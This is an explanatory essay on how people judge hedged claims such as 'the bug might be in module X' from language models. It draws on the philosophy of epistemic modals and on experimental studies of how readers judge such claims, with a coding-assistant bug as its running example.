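# How people judge hedged claims from language models

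## What does a hedged claim say, and what can a user judge about it?

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "might", "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce hedged claims about subjects such as software, medicines and law, and readers have to decide what to make of them. Two groups of researchers study parts of that decision. Philosophers and linguists study what a sentence with "might" means and when it is true, mostly in conversations between people. Researchers in human-computer interaction study whether users accept a model's answers and whether hedging affects this. The two literatures overlap less than one would expect, and results about human speakers may not hold for models.

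### One bug, four judgements

A programmer's software crashes. She pastes the error trace (the log of which functions were running when it failed) into a coding assistant, which replies, "The bug might be in module X." Several lines of the trace pass through module X, so there is some evidence for the reply. But an hour earlier, the programmer ruled out module X by replacing it with a simple stand-in and getting exactly the same crash, and the assistant does not have that result.

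Without the hedge, the reply would simply state that the bug is in module X. This is the embedded claim, which linguists call the prejacent. The programmer knows that the embedded claim is false, but she can still ask whether the reply was true, whether the assistant was reasonable to make it, how probable the embedded claim is, and what she should do next.

A hedged claim isn't necessarily false just because the claim inside it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines an epistemic possibility, which "might" expresses here, as something that a given body of information does not rule out. Its example is a speaker whose grandmother is travelling in South America and who cannot remember the itinerary. If the grandmother is in Brazil, "My grandmother is in Venezuela" is false, but "My grandmother might be in Venezuela" still seems true when that speaker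 says it. Similarly, "the bug might be in module X" can be true when the bug is in module Y. But its truth may depend on which information is considered, because the trace alone does not rule out module X, while the trace and the test together do. Philosophers disagree about which body of information counts, and some deny that "might" adds anything to the content of the sentence beyond a signal of low confidence.

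Whether a statement is reasonable depends on the evidence behind it and on whether it was worth making. A statement can be reasonable but false, or true but unreasonable. In another of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases, Ian and Eliza are looking for Mara in a game of hide-and-seek, and Ian says that she might be in the kitchen, since they have not looked there yet. Mara hears this from the closet. If her knowledge counts, the remark is false, but Ian had good reason to make it. The assistant's reply about module X can be described the same way.

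The opposite case is a statement that is true but misleading. Suppose the program has 200 modules and the assistant has no trace. "The bug might be in module X" is then true, but so is the same claim about every other module. The philosophers Dougherty and Rysiew argue that nearly everything is possible on a person's evidence in this weak sense, so mentioning a possibility conveys that there is some reason to take it seriously. The assistant's statement would therefore suggest a reason to suspect module X when there is none.

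The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The ways it lists to limit the damage from a model's mistakes include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. The reply about module X expresses uncertainty but doesn't give the programmer that information. If it had named the lines of the trace that pointed to module X, she could have compared them with her test.

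Probability is easier in one respect, because it is clear whose information to use. The programmer wants to know how likely the embedded claim is given everything she has, including the test result. That result can change the probability a lot, as some invented figures show. Suppose the trace alone makes it 40% likely that the bug is in module X. If the test always exposes a fault there, a clean result lowers the probability to zero. If the test misses such a fault one time in twenty, and always clears module X when the bug is elsewhere, a clean result lowers it to (0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6), or about 3%. That is a fair reading of the trace and the test together, though 40% was still a fair reading of the trace alone.

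The programmer's next step depends on the effort involved as well as on probability. If the test is conclusive, she should leave module X alone, and it would help to paste the test result into the conversation and ask again. If she has only the weaker test and the module is ten lines long, she may as well read it.

The same four judgements apply when more is at stake. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a painkiller without mentioning her kidney disease, and it answers, "I'm not sure, but this dose seems safe." The answer may be reasonable given what she typed, but she, like the programmer, has information that the model lacks. The dose is less likely to be safe for her than for a randomly chosen adult, so she should ask a pharmacist before she takes it. Relying on a wrong answer could harm her, whereas the programmer would lose an hour.

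A warning reverses this. Suppose a tenant describes a smell in his kitchen, and the model replies, "It's unclear, but this could be a gas leak." He suspects the drains and puts the chance of a leak at one in fifty. He thinks the embedded claim is almost certainly false, but he would still be right to leave the flat and call the gas emergency line.

### The forms of a hedge

Different forms of hedge can convey different things. The table shows the reply about module X written in five forms.

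| Form | Example | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | "The bug might be in module X." | Module X is still a candidate |
| Probability word | "The bug is probably in module X." | Module X is more likely than not |
| First-person doubt | "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that the bug is in module X." | The speaker leans towards module X without being certain |
| Impersonal doubt | "It's unclear, but it seems like the bug is in module X." | The evidence leans towards module X without settling the matter |
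| Number | "There is a 40% chance that the bug is in module X." | A degree of likelihood |

"Might" is the least informative of these. A speaker can sensibly say that the special theory of relativity might be true and might be false, but would contradict herself by saying that it is probably true and probably false. The programmer can therefore infer very little about a claim's probability from a bare "might". Words such as "probably" can at least be put in order. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express uncertainty, describes scales that run from "almost no chance" through "probably" to "almost certain", which researchers map onto values between 0 and 1.

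First-person and impersonal expressions of doubt look nearly interchangeable. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote both kinds of hedge for answers from a fictional medical search engine. Each answer originally opened with "Yes" or "No". They replaced that word with a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but I would guess that" in the first-person version or "There is uncertainty, but it seems like" in the impersonal version, and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

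The wording may matter, though, to someone with information of her own. The programmer's test gives her no grounds to dispute "I'm not sure", which describes the assistant's position, but she can dispute "it's unclear", because it is clear to her. Like "might", the impersonal form doesn't specify whose information is meant. The impersonal "it seems" and the personal "I would guess" are also stronger than "might" in one way, because they present module X as more likely than the other candidates, while "might" presents it only as possible.

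In their answers, models mix these forms freely. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) catalogued the wordings that chat models of 2023 produced when asked to signal their certainty. They found 105 expressions of doubt, which they call "weakeners", and 76 expressions of confidence, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", which they call "strengtheners". Many weakeners combine two expressions of doubt, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's". Some wordings fell between the two groups, and the paper calls these "weakened strengtheners". Numbers can also be combined with the other forms. Microsoft's guidance for designers lists "I am 60% confident that…" next to "I'm not sure, but it seems…" as first-person expressions of uncertainty.

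A number is often no more exact than a word, though it looks more exact. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people treat multiples of five as round numbers and hear them as approximate. Someone may say 50 when the figure is 47, but a speaker who says 52 probably means 52. "A 40% chance" therefore probably means about 40%.

People also hedge for reasons unrelated to evidence. A teacher who tells a student "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt about it and just be polite. Others hedge to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. A model's output can be ambiguous in the same way. "You might want to look at module X" is a suggestion that makes no claim about where the bug is, even if most programmers would infer one.

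### Reliance, calibration and discrimination

Studies of users mostly concern the last of the four judgements, what to do, and they distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is behaviour. A user relies on a model's answer when she acts on it or adopts it as her own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes much the same distinction, describing trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance in terms of whether people act on the advice.

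A user can act on a hedged claim without trusting the assistant that made it. For example, a programmer who thinks poorly of the assistant may still open module X because she has a deadline and no better idea.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers use these terms. Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, as when the assistant blames module X and the programmer rewrites it, but the bug is in module Y. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the assistant points to module Y and she looks elsewhere. Appropriate reliance requires that the user can tell good advice from bad and acts accordingly. If the assistant is right 95 times in 100 and the programmer follows it every time, she will do well, but Raees and Papangelis would call this compliance rather than appropriate reliance, because she has not told the good answers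 from the bad ones.

Under these definitions, advice is either correct or incorrect, which makes them hard to apply to a hedged claim. "The bug might be in module X" can be true and reasonable even if module X turns out to be fine. In practice, researchers judge the answer without the hedge. Kim and colleagues count agreement with a wrong "yes" as a sign of overreliance, whether or not the "yes" came with "I'm not sure". By this measure, a user can overrely on a "might" claim that was true and reasonable.

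Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual test, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. In symbols, a model is calibrated if P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every value of p that it uses. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so if the assistant gives a 40% chance that a bug is in module X and the bug is in module Y, that one case does not show that 40% was the wrong figure.

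Discrimination is how well a signal, or a person, separates right answers from wrong ones. An assistant discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it is right about a bug than when it is wrong. It can discriminate well but be badly calibrated, or be well calibrated but discriminate badly. If an assistant attaches "60% confident" to each of 100 diagnoses and 60 are right, its calibration is perfect, but its figures don't help a user decide which diagnoses to check. If another assistant attaches 90% to every right diagnosis and 80% to every wrong one, and is right half the time, it is far too confident, but a user who notices the pattern can sort its answers without error. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) similarly explains that poor calibration leads the user to misread a confidence score, while a complete lack of discrimination leaves the score with no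 information.

To check whether a verbal hedge such as "might" is calibrated, a person must first decide what probability it stands for. They can check discrimination without that step, by counting whether answers with "might" are wrong more often than plain statements.

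## Whose information decides whether a "might" claim is true?

The error trace is consistent with a fault in module X, but the programmer's test rules that out, so whether the assistant's reply is true depends on whose information counts. Philosophers developed their answers for human speakers, and applying them to a coding assistant is an inference. It also requires an assumption about what information a language model has. The assumption here is just that the assistant's information is the trace.

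### The theories and their verdicts

Most of the theories can use the same definition. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. Let i be the set of worlds that some body of information leaves open. For any embedded claim p:

"It might be that p" is true relative to i if and only if p is true in at least one world in i.

Suppose the bug must be in module X, Y or Z. The trace passes through all three, so it leaves open some worlds where the bug is in X, some where it is in Y and some where it is in Z. The programmer's test removes the worlds where it is in X. "The bug might be in module X" is therefore true relative to the trace alone but false relative to the trace and the test together. Extra information can only remove worlds, so it can make a true "might" claim false but can't make a false one true. *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive* (MacFarlane, 2008) uses this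 definition for both contextualism and relativism, and changes only the rule for whose information supplies i.

Contextualists hold that the situation in which someone makes a "might" claim determines whose information decides whether it is true. According to speaker contextualism, the speaker's information does, so a "might" claim is true if the embedded claim is compatible with what the speaker knows at the time. On this view, the assistant's reply is true, and the programmer's test doesn't change that.

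MacFarlane rejects this view but mentions two points in its favour. First, people use "might" on the basis of their own ignorance, so someone with no idea where Joe is can say that he might be in Boston without checking what anyone else knows. Second, "Joe might be in Boston, but I know he isn't" sounds contradictory, as it should if "might" means roughly "for all I know".

Group contextualists hold that the truth of a "might" claim depends on the information of a relevant group, such as the speaker and the audience, or a wider community. Someone asked whether the universe might expand forever can sensibly answer that only a scientist would know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that the scientific community's information can count even when no scientist is present.

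On this view, the assistant's reply is true if the group contains only the assistant and false if it also includes the programmer. There is a good case for including her, since she asked the question and the reply is meant to help her find the bug. But the theory needs a general rule for membership, and Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson (2005), in *Epistemic Modals in Context*, could not find a plausible one. One candidate is that the group always includes the speaker. If Jack forgets how many fingers he has but Jill knows he has ten, she cannot truly say "He might have eight fingers". But when a military instructor tells soldiers to clear the trees if there might be snipers in them, he means the soldiers' information, not his own. A contextualist can add an exception for such sentences, but other cases require more exceptions.

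Group contextualists also have to decide how to pool what the members know. The philosopher Paul Teller imagined two detectives on a murder case. One knows that the victim's nephew was ten miles away all evening, and the other knows that the murder took place between seven and eight. Neither detective alone can rule out the nephew, but their combined knowledge does. The same could happen with the bug if the trace showed a crash at eleven and the programmer, who had not read the times, knew that nobody had switched on module X before noon. If pooled knowledge counts, the assistant's reply would be false, although neither party could yet tell. MacFarlane objects that each detective expects the other to know something extra, so it would be rash for either to claim that their pooled knowledge fails to rule out the nephew. Yet it doesn't seem rash for either to say that the nephew might have done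 it.

Objectivists go further and count information that nobody has yet. In Ian Hacking's example, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would show that the wrecked ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking holds that the mate said something false, because a practicable investigation would have ruled out the bay. By this standard the assistant's reply is false, since it could have found out by asking the programmer. The reply would be false even if she had not run her test yet, as long as the test was easy to run.

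MacFarlane replies that the mate could sensibly say that the treasure might be in the bay or might be further south, and then suggest checking the log to rule one out. If Hacking were right, the mate would be making two claims and then admitting that one of them may be false. Egan and colleagues consider an even more demanding view, that a "might" claim is false if anyone in the world knows that the embedded claim is false. On that view, nobody could truly say that something might be so and might not be so if anyone knew the answer.

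Relativists hold that a "might" claim is true or false only relative to the person assessing it. It is true for that person if the embedded claim is compatible with what they know at the time. Egan and colleagues and MacFarlane reached this view largely independently, and Andy Egan defended it again in 2007. The assistant's reply is true for a colleague who has seen only the trace but false for the programmer, although it would have been true for her before she ran the test. On this view, she and her colleague assess the same claim, and neither is mistaken.

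Von Fintel and Gillies raise a series of problems for relativism in *CIA Leaks*. In later work they kept the contextualist definition but dropped the idea that the situation always determines a single body of information. They proposed that a "might" claim can make several readings available at once, one for each group that could be relevant. In *Epistemic Modals*, MacFarlane (2010), who disagrees with them, sets out the rules of the proposal. A speaker may make the claim if she is in a position to assert at least one of the readings. A listener may reject it if he thinks the strongest reading he has an opinion on is false. The speaker may then withdraw the claim or fall back on a weaker reading.

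These rules fit the case of module X. The assistant's reply is proper because it is true on the reading that concerns the trace alone. The programmer can reject it because it is false on the strongest reading, which combines her information with the assistant's. But MacFarlane points out that the rules for speakers and listeners can conflict. In the game Mastermind, one player guesses a hidden code of colours. The player who set the code can tell the guesser that there might be two reds, meaning that the clues so far allow it, even if he knows that there aren't. Since he also hears his own hint, the rule for listeners would let him deny it.

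Expressivists deny that "might" describes anyone's information. On a simple version, a speaker who says "The bug might be in module X" is advising the listener not to ignore module X, or expressing a little confidence that the bug is there. Advice can be good or bad, but not true or false. A related approach starts from the possible worlds that the people in a conversation jointly treat as open, and takes "might" to test whether the embedded claim holds in any of them. If it does, the conversation carries on unchanged, and if it doesn't, the test fails. *Asserting Epistemic Modals* (Rudin, 2022) attributes this "consistency test" to Frank Veltman. On either version, the programmer can refuse to treat module X as a candidate without accusing the assistant of misdescribing the trace.

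Longer sentences provide some evidence for this approach. Seth Yalcin observed that "Suppose that it is raining and it might not be raining" is hard to make sense of. If "might" only described somebody's information, the supposition should be easy, because it can be raining even when someone's information leaves open that it isn't. But longer sentences also cause trouble for the simple version. A manager who says "If the bug might be in module X, we should delay the release" isn't advising anyone to take module X seriously, and may go on to say that the bug can't be there. MacFarlane argues that a theory of "might" as a kind of speech act doesn't explain what the word contributes to such sentences. The test version can explain them more easily, because the test can form part of the meaning of the whole sentence.

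| View | When the reply about module X is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker contextualism | The speaker's information leaves module X open | True |
| Group contextualism | The relevant group's information leaves module X open | False if the programmer belongs to the group, otherwise true |
| Objectivism | Neither existing information nor a practicable check rules out module X | False |
| Relativism | The assessor's information leaves module X open | False for the programmer, true for someone with only the trace |
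| Several readings | Each reading has its own condition | True on the assistant's information, false on the combined information |
| Expressivism | The reply does not describe information | Not true or false on the simple version; the programmer can refuse to treat module X as open |

### Eavesdroppers and disagreement

The main argument against contextualism concerns people who overhear a reasonable "might" claim and reject it. In an example from Egan and colleagues, a news anchor asks a reporter, Myles, where Professor Granger is. Myles says she might be in Prague, since she had planned to go there and none of his colleagues knows whether she went. Granger, who is watching from a beach in the South Pacific, knows she isn't in Prague. Myles used "might" as any competent speaker would, but it seems to Granger that he has got something wrong.

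MacFarlane compares two remarks to isolate the effect of "might". You overhear Sally talking about Joe, whom you saw in Berkeley an hour ago. If she says that she knows nothing to rule out his being in Boston, you have no reason to think what she said is false. If she says "Joe might be in Boston right now", it seems natural to reject it. Under speaker contextualism, the two remarks are true in the same circumstances, so you should treat them alike. Similarly, the programmer doesn't object to "Nothing in the trace rules out module X", but she can answer "No, it can't be" to "The bug might be in module X".

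Speaker contextualism makes this disagreement hard to explain. If the assistant's reply concerns the trace, and the programmer's "it can't be" concerns everything she knows, both statements are true and don't conflict. Yet the speakers in such exchanges seem to contradict each other.

Including the programmer in the relevant group restores the contradiction, but MacFarlane argues that a contextualist has to enlarge the group further. You would reject Sally's remark just as readily if you heard it through a wiretap, or on a recording a year later. For all these rejections to be correct, the group has to include everyone who will ever consider the claim. Extra information can only rule out possibilities, so each new member also makes it harder for the claim to be true. Sally would be asserting that nobody who ever considers her remark will know that Joe is elsewhere, and she has no grounds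 for that.

Better-informed listeners can't agree with a "might" claim, which is also hard to explain. In another case from Egan and colleagues, Holmes and Watson are in London, listening through a hidden microphone as Moriarty says that Holmes might have gone to Paris. If the claim is about what Moriarty's gang knows, it is true, and Watson should be able to say "That's right". But he can't say that with Holmes sitting beside him. Words that clearly depend on the speaker's situation, such as "local", behave differently. If Myles, in Cleveland, says that many local bars are full of football fans, Granger can say "That's right" from the South Pacific, although the bars aren't local to her.

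Contextualists can reply that a listener who rejects a "might" claim is denying only the embedded claim. If someone says "It's rumored that you are leaving California" and you answer "That's completely false!", you are denying that you're leaving, not that the rumour exists. Similarly, the programmer's "No" could mean just that the bug isn't in module X. This is plausible for a bare "No", but MacFarlane gives reasons to doubt that it covers every case. A listener can say explicitly that the claim that Joe *might* be in Boston was false, and this still sounds natural. The explanation also doesn't extend to similar words. If "That's wrong" could always pick out the embedded claim, then a programmer who heard "It's unlikely that the bug is in module X" could answer "That's wrong, I've tested it and it's fine", which sounds confused.

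Rudin defends speaker contextualism differently, by changing the theory of assertion. On the usual account, from Robert Stalnaker, to assert something is to propose adding it to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. If "The bug might be in module X" is about the assistant's information, the programmer's "No" should then mean that the assistant already has information that rules out module X, which it clearly doesn't mean. Rudin suggests that a speaker instead presents her own information as a certain kind and proposes that the shared information should be of that kind too. For an ordinary claim such as "The bug is in module Y", this gives the same result as Stalnaker's account. With a "might" claim, the speaker proposes that the shared information should leave the embedded claim open. The programmer can reject that proposal because of her test, even though the assistant's reply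 was true.

This is a serious reply because it explains the disagreement without enlarging the group whose information counts. It separates whether a "might" claim is true from whether to go along with it, so a listener's refusal to go along doesn't show that the claim was false.

### Speakers who say "I was wrong"

The retraction argument is about how speakers later judge their own claims. When George tells Sally that he has just seen Joe in Berkeley, she can naturally say "Okay, then, scratch that. I was wrong." It would be strange for her to accept that Joe can't be in Boston but stand by what she said earlier. Yet speaker contextualism seems to imply that she should stand by it, because her information at the time left open that Joe was in Boston. By contrast, the person who passed on the rumour about California has nothing to take back, because there really was a rumour.

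MacFarlane distinguishes taking back a claim from admitting that it was unreasonable to make. Sally can concede that what she said was wrong without conceding that it was unreasonable to say.

Group contextualists can explain Sally's retraction by counting George as a member of the group. But she would retract just as readily if she found Joe's itinerary on the floor by chance, which need not involve anyone else's knowledge. For relativists, it matters only that she now knows more, however she found out. Retraction is also hard for simple expressivism to explain. Sally never believed that Joe was in Boston, and it was sensible to mention the possibility, so it isn't obvious what she could have been wrong about.

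Contextualists answer that speakers often don't retract "might" claims. In an example from von Fintel and Gillies, Alex tells Billy that her keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, finds nothing and asks irritably why Alex said that. Alex protests that she didn't say they were in the drawer, only that they might be. This sounds like a good defence, which suggests that Alex's original claim was true.

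MacFarlane answers that Billy is asking whether Alex had good reason to speak, and relativists agree that she did. If Billy asks whether she still stands by her claim, MacFarlane finds it less clear that she can say yes. He also allows that "might" is sometimes short for "as far as I know, it might", in which case the speaker has nothing to retract. This concession is reasonable, but it makes relativism harder to refute, because a relativist can say that any speaker who won't retract her claim was only talking about what she knew. Both sides rely on their own sense of what sounds natural. Experimenters have since compared these intuitions with the judgements of ordinary speakers.

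Hacking points out that after someone loses a fair lottery, people still say it was possible that he would win. If later knowledge made earlier possibility claims false, they should say instead that it had only seemed possible. MacFarlane replies that the sentence is about how the draw could have gone, not about what anyone knew. He no longer accepts the sentence when it is changed to "It was perfectly possible that he had the winning ticket".

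### Why make a claim that others will call false?

Relativism easily explains why people reject and retract "might" claims, but makes it less clear why anyone would make them. A colleague who suggests module X often knows that the programmer has spent longer on the problem. If relativism is correct, he can foresee that she may call his claim false and that he may soon have to withdraw it. People normally try to say what is true, so relativists have to explain whose assessment a speaker should care about.

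Egan and colleagues conclude that people should say what is true in their own context. They reject a rule that a claim must be true for everyone, because speakers could then hardly ever use "might". They also reject a rule that a claim need only be true for someone, because a person could then announce that rotting flesh tastes great on the grounds that it does to vultures. Under the rule they accept, Myles spoke properly, and so did the colleague who suggested module X.

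This rule permits the colleague's claim but doesn't explain why it is worth making. MacFarlane concedes that a speaker might hold back a claim that she knows she will have to retract almost immediately. He later answers that "might" helps people keep track of which possibilities are open and which are closed while they investigate something. That works best when such claims are easy to make and easy to reject. If the colleague suggests module X and the programmer says that she has tested it, the exchange takes a few seconds and both can then concentrate on modules Y and Z. This explains well why the practice is useful, but it isn't an argument for relativism in particular because, as MacFarlane acknowledges, von Fintel and Gillies can accept it too.

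Hints are harder to explain. The Mastermind player says that there might be two reds when he knows that there aren't, so his claim is false even in his own context. MacFarlane treats it as a claim about what the guesser knows. Egan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone who knows the way out of a maze tells her companion that the exit "might be that way". They suggest that she is voicing his thoughts rather than making a simple assertion, and admit that needing this explanation is unfortunate.

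Richard Dietz pointed out that relativism also has trouble with assessors who know less than the speaker. Suppose the programmer says "The bug can't be in module X", and a new colleague who has seen neither the trace nor the test hears her. As far as he knows, the bug could be in module X. The simplest form of relativism implies that he should call her statement false, which is absurd because he has no grounds for disputing it.

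MacFarlane responds by letting the assessor's situation determine which information is relevant. Someone who only wants to find the bug may use her own information, but someone deciding whether a speaker is a trustworthy source should usually combine the speaker's information with her own. The new colleague can then no longer dismiss the programmer's statement. The programmer can still reject the assistant's suggestion of module X, because her test rules it out even when she takes the trace into account. But if the assistant rules out module Z because of a line in the trace that she skipped, the assistant's claim isn't false just because she didn't read that line. The revision gives sensible verdicts in all of these cases, but without a firm rule for which information is relevant, it is difficult to say in advance what relativism predicts.

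## How do people judge a "might" claim when they know more than the speaker?

The arguments about eavesdroppers and retraction depend on what sounds natural to competent speakers, which philosophers disagree about. Several research teams have therefore tested the examples on ordinary English speakers. Their online participants typically read a short story in which someone makes a reasonable "might" claim, but the participants know that the embedded claim is false. They are in roughly the same position as the programmer after she has tested module X, except that the speakers in the stories are all human and the readers have nothing at stake.

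### Do people call the claim false?

Simple relativism implies that people should call a "might" claim false whenever their own information rules out the embedded claim. Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, tested this prediction in four experiments. In their main story, a mobster called Fat Tony fakes his death and plants convincing evidence of his murder at the docks. He then watches a panel of experts on television discussing whether he is dead. Two of them have studied the evidence. Expert A says "Fat Tony is dead", while Expert B says "Fat Tony might be dead".

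In the first experiment in *Might do better* (Beddor and Egan, 2018), 130 participants each rated one statement on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One group rated the statement that what Expert A said is true, another rated the statement that it is false, and two more groups did the same for Expert B. Everyone knew that Fat Tony was alive, so simple relativism predicts the same ratings for both experts. Participants agreed that Expert A had said something false, but they were more inclined to call Expert B's claim true than false, with average ratings of about 5 for "true" and about 2 for "false".

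In the philosophers' examples, the eavesdropper usually gives a verdict, so the second experiment added one. Fat Tony tells his henchmen that one expert's claim is true or that it is false, and 123 participants rated how much they agreed with him. For Expert B's claim, the averages were about 5 when he called it true and about 3 when he called it false. This is closer to what relativists expect, but participants still preferred "true". Beddor and Egan suggest that readers try to interpret speakers charitably. In the first experiment, readers could do this by siding with the expert, but in the second they had to choose between the expert and Fat Tony.

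Both results fit speaker contextualism better than simple relativism, but not perfectly. If Expert B was talking about the evidence available to the panel, Fat Tony is plainly wrong to call the claim false, so an average rating of 3 for that verdict is surprisingly high. Knobe and Yalcin conclude only that one argument for relativism fails, because people don't generally make the judgements the argument relies on.

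### Taking back a claim that wasn't false

The third experiment continues the story with new evidence that Fat Tony is alive. Each expert then says, "I was wrong — Fat Tony was actually alive." Eighty-two participants rated whether one of the experts was right to say "I was wrong". They agreed that Expert A was right, but gave Expert B an intermediate rating. This result is hard to interpret because Expert B mentions that Fat Tony was alive, so participants could have thought he was correcting a belief about Fat Tony rather than withdrawing his "might" claim.

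The fourth experiment avoids this problem by asking about retraction and falsity separately. It also uses a new story, adapted from MacFarlane's example. Sally considers all her information, concludes that there is no way to know for sure, and says "Joe might be in Boston." George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley, and tells her. In a second version, Sally says "Joe is in Boston" instead. Some of the 159 participants rated whether it was appropriate for Sally to withdraw her statement, for example by saying "Ok, scratch that". The others rated whether what she said was false.

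Participants gave the two questions similar ratings for the plain statement. For the "might" claim, agreement that Sally could appropriately take it back averaged above 5, while agreement that it was false averaged only about 3. Participants thus thought it appropriate for her to take the claim back without being inclined to call it false. This weakens the argument from retraction, in which relativists point out that Sally would naturally take back her claim and infer that she now regards it as false.

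The comparison with the plain statement is flawed because the Sally who says "Joe is in Boston" has just concluded that she can't know where he is. Her statement is unreasonable as well as false, so some of the difference between "is" and "might" may reflect disapproval of her carelessness. This doesn't affect the gap between retraction and falsity for the "might" claim, since Sally was equally careful in both groups.

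Knobe and Yalcin suggest that people retract a statement to undo its effect on the conversation. They note that speakers also retract commands and questions, which are neither true nor false. When Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, she leaves the conversation in a state where someone could sensibly add that he is there. By saying "scratch that", she signals that she no longer wants it in that state. Rudin's similar proposal also separates whether a "might" claim is true from whether to go along with it.

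Rejection seems to work like retraction. Beddor and Egan describe a 2015 experiment in which the philosopher Justin Khoo asked participants to imagine that they were involved in the Fat Tony investigation and knew he was alive. Their agreement that the expert's "might" claim was false averaged only 2.4, but their agreement that it would be appropriate to reject the claim, by saying something like "No, Fat Tony is alive, he faked his own death", averaged 5. A contextualist can accept both results, especially since the suggested reply could deny only the embedded claim that Fat Tony is dead.

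### Can both speakers be right?

When someone calls Expert B's claim true, a relativist can say that they have adopted the expert's point of view, so it is hard to test relativism by asking whether a single claim is true. In *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*, Khoo and Phillips asked instead whether two claims are compatible. Suppose one person says that something could have happened and another says that it couldn't have. According to relativists, the second person denies exactly what the first asserts, so anyone who assesses both claims from a single point of view must find one of them false. According to contextualists, each speaker may be talking about their own evidence, so both can be right.

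The 240 participants read about two police inspectors. Inspector A finds evidence at the docks that suggests, but doesn't prove, that Fat Tony died there. Inspector B watches security footage that proves he didn't. In one version, Inspector A reports that Fat Tony "could have died at the docks" and Inspector B reports that he couldn't have. In another, the inspectors are watching television in their separate homes when the Chief of Police says that Fat Tony could have died at the docks. Inspector A says that what the Chief said is true, and Inspector B says that it is false. All the participants then rated the statement that at least one of the inspectors' claims must be false.

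The television version is also a problem for contextualists. On their view, the Chief's single claim concerns one body of evidence, so the inspectors can't both be right about it. But participants didn't clearly agree that one inspector must be wrong. Their agreement averaged 4.38 for the "could have" claims, compared with 5.96 for plain claims about whether Fat Tony died at the docks. Whether the inspectors made two claims of their own or judged the Chief's made no significant difference.

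A further comparison suggests that participants understood the task. When Inspector A said "I have served on the police force for twenty years" and Inspector B said that he himself had not, agreement that one of them must be wrong averaged 2.64. When the inspectors instead gave opposite verdicts on the Chief's statement about his own twenty years of service, agreement averaged 5.67. Participants distinguished two claims about different people from two verdicts on the same claim, so confusion about who was talking about what probably doesn't explain the results for "could have".

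Khoo and Phillips attribute the middling ratings to people interpreting the claims differently. If the Chief is talking about his own evidence, one inspector must be wrong. But he may be talking about the best available evidence, which differs between the two inspectors' situations. They add that calling a claim "true" means that it is true in one's own situation, so on the second interpretation both inspectors can be right. Answers varied more for the "could have" claims (standard deviation 2.10) than for the plain ones (1.33), which fits this explanation. However, answers would also vary more if people found the question difficult and guessed.

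*Epistemic Modal Disagreement* (Katz and Salerno, 2015) gives some reason to worry about guessing. In the first of its two studies, 265 participants each judged one of four cases. In every case, one speaker says that something might be so, and a better-informed person says or thinks that it can't be. Participants had to say whether both claims could be true at the same time.

| Case | How the two people are related | Share saying that both can be right |
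|---|---|---|
| A man in the distance might be Fred | Separate observers, one of them closer to the man | 62% |
| Joe might be in Boston | Partners in the same conversation | 37% |
| Sally and her friend might have missed their bus | A bystander overhears Sally | 74% |
| Joe might be in Boston | An FBI agent listens through a hidden microphone | About 50% |

Relativists would expect low figures in every row. A contextualist who counts the information of everyone in the conversation can explain the first three rows, because only the second case has both people in the same conversation. The FBI case doesn't fit this explanation, since the agent isn't part of Sally's conversation, yet half of the participants thought the two claims conflicted.

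The second study had 16 cases, which combined four relations between the speakers with four topics. The speakers were in the same conversation or in unrelated ones, or one was eavesdropping on the other from nearby or from a distance. They talked about a performer in a coffee shop, a maths test, a bus or the origins of the Mesoamericans. Each participant judged four cases, and each case had 120 to 150 participants.

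The relation between the speakers made little difference, although a contextualist would expect it to matter a great deal. Between 46% and 52% of participants saw a conflict for each relation. The subject had a larger effect, with 39% seeing a conflict for the coffee shop, 42% for the maths test, 55% for the bus and 60% for the academic debate. No theory of "might" implies this effect. Katz suggests that people who are unsure how to answer go by how likely such speakers are to disagree, and academics who write about each other's work in journals often disagree.

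The bus case also gave different results in the two studies. About 74% of participants in the first study thought that Sally and the eavesdropping bystander could both be right, but only about 45% did in the corresponding case in the second. About a quarter of participants in the second study also failed a screening question in which two people clearly disagreed about the exact price of a flight. Katz excluded these people, but if a quarter of people get the question wrong in an easy case, it probably isn't a precise way to measure judgements about a hard one.

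### What the listener wants to find out

In most of these experiments, nobody in the story has a reason to ask whether the "might" claim is true. Beddor and Egan added such reasons to their stories and found that they changed people's answers. Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question that people in a conversation are trying to settle. If a detective wants to know whether Fat Tony is dead, the question under discussion is about Fat Tony, but if she wants to know whether the forensic expert did his job properly, it is about the expert.

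Their first experiment gave 104 participants a medical story. John has a rare disease, and every drug in the published studies has failed. His doctor mentions a new drug and says "Accuphine might cure you", adding that its trial results aren't out yet. But a researcher John knows has learned that the drug doesn't work and would probably harm him seriously. In one version, John wants to know whether to take the drug. In the other, he already knows the trial results and wants to know whether his doctor is good at his job. In both versions, he asks the researcher whether what his doctor said is true, and participants chose which answer was correct.

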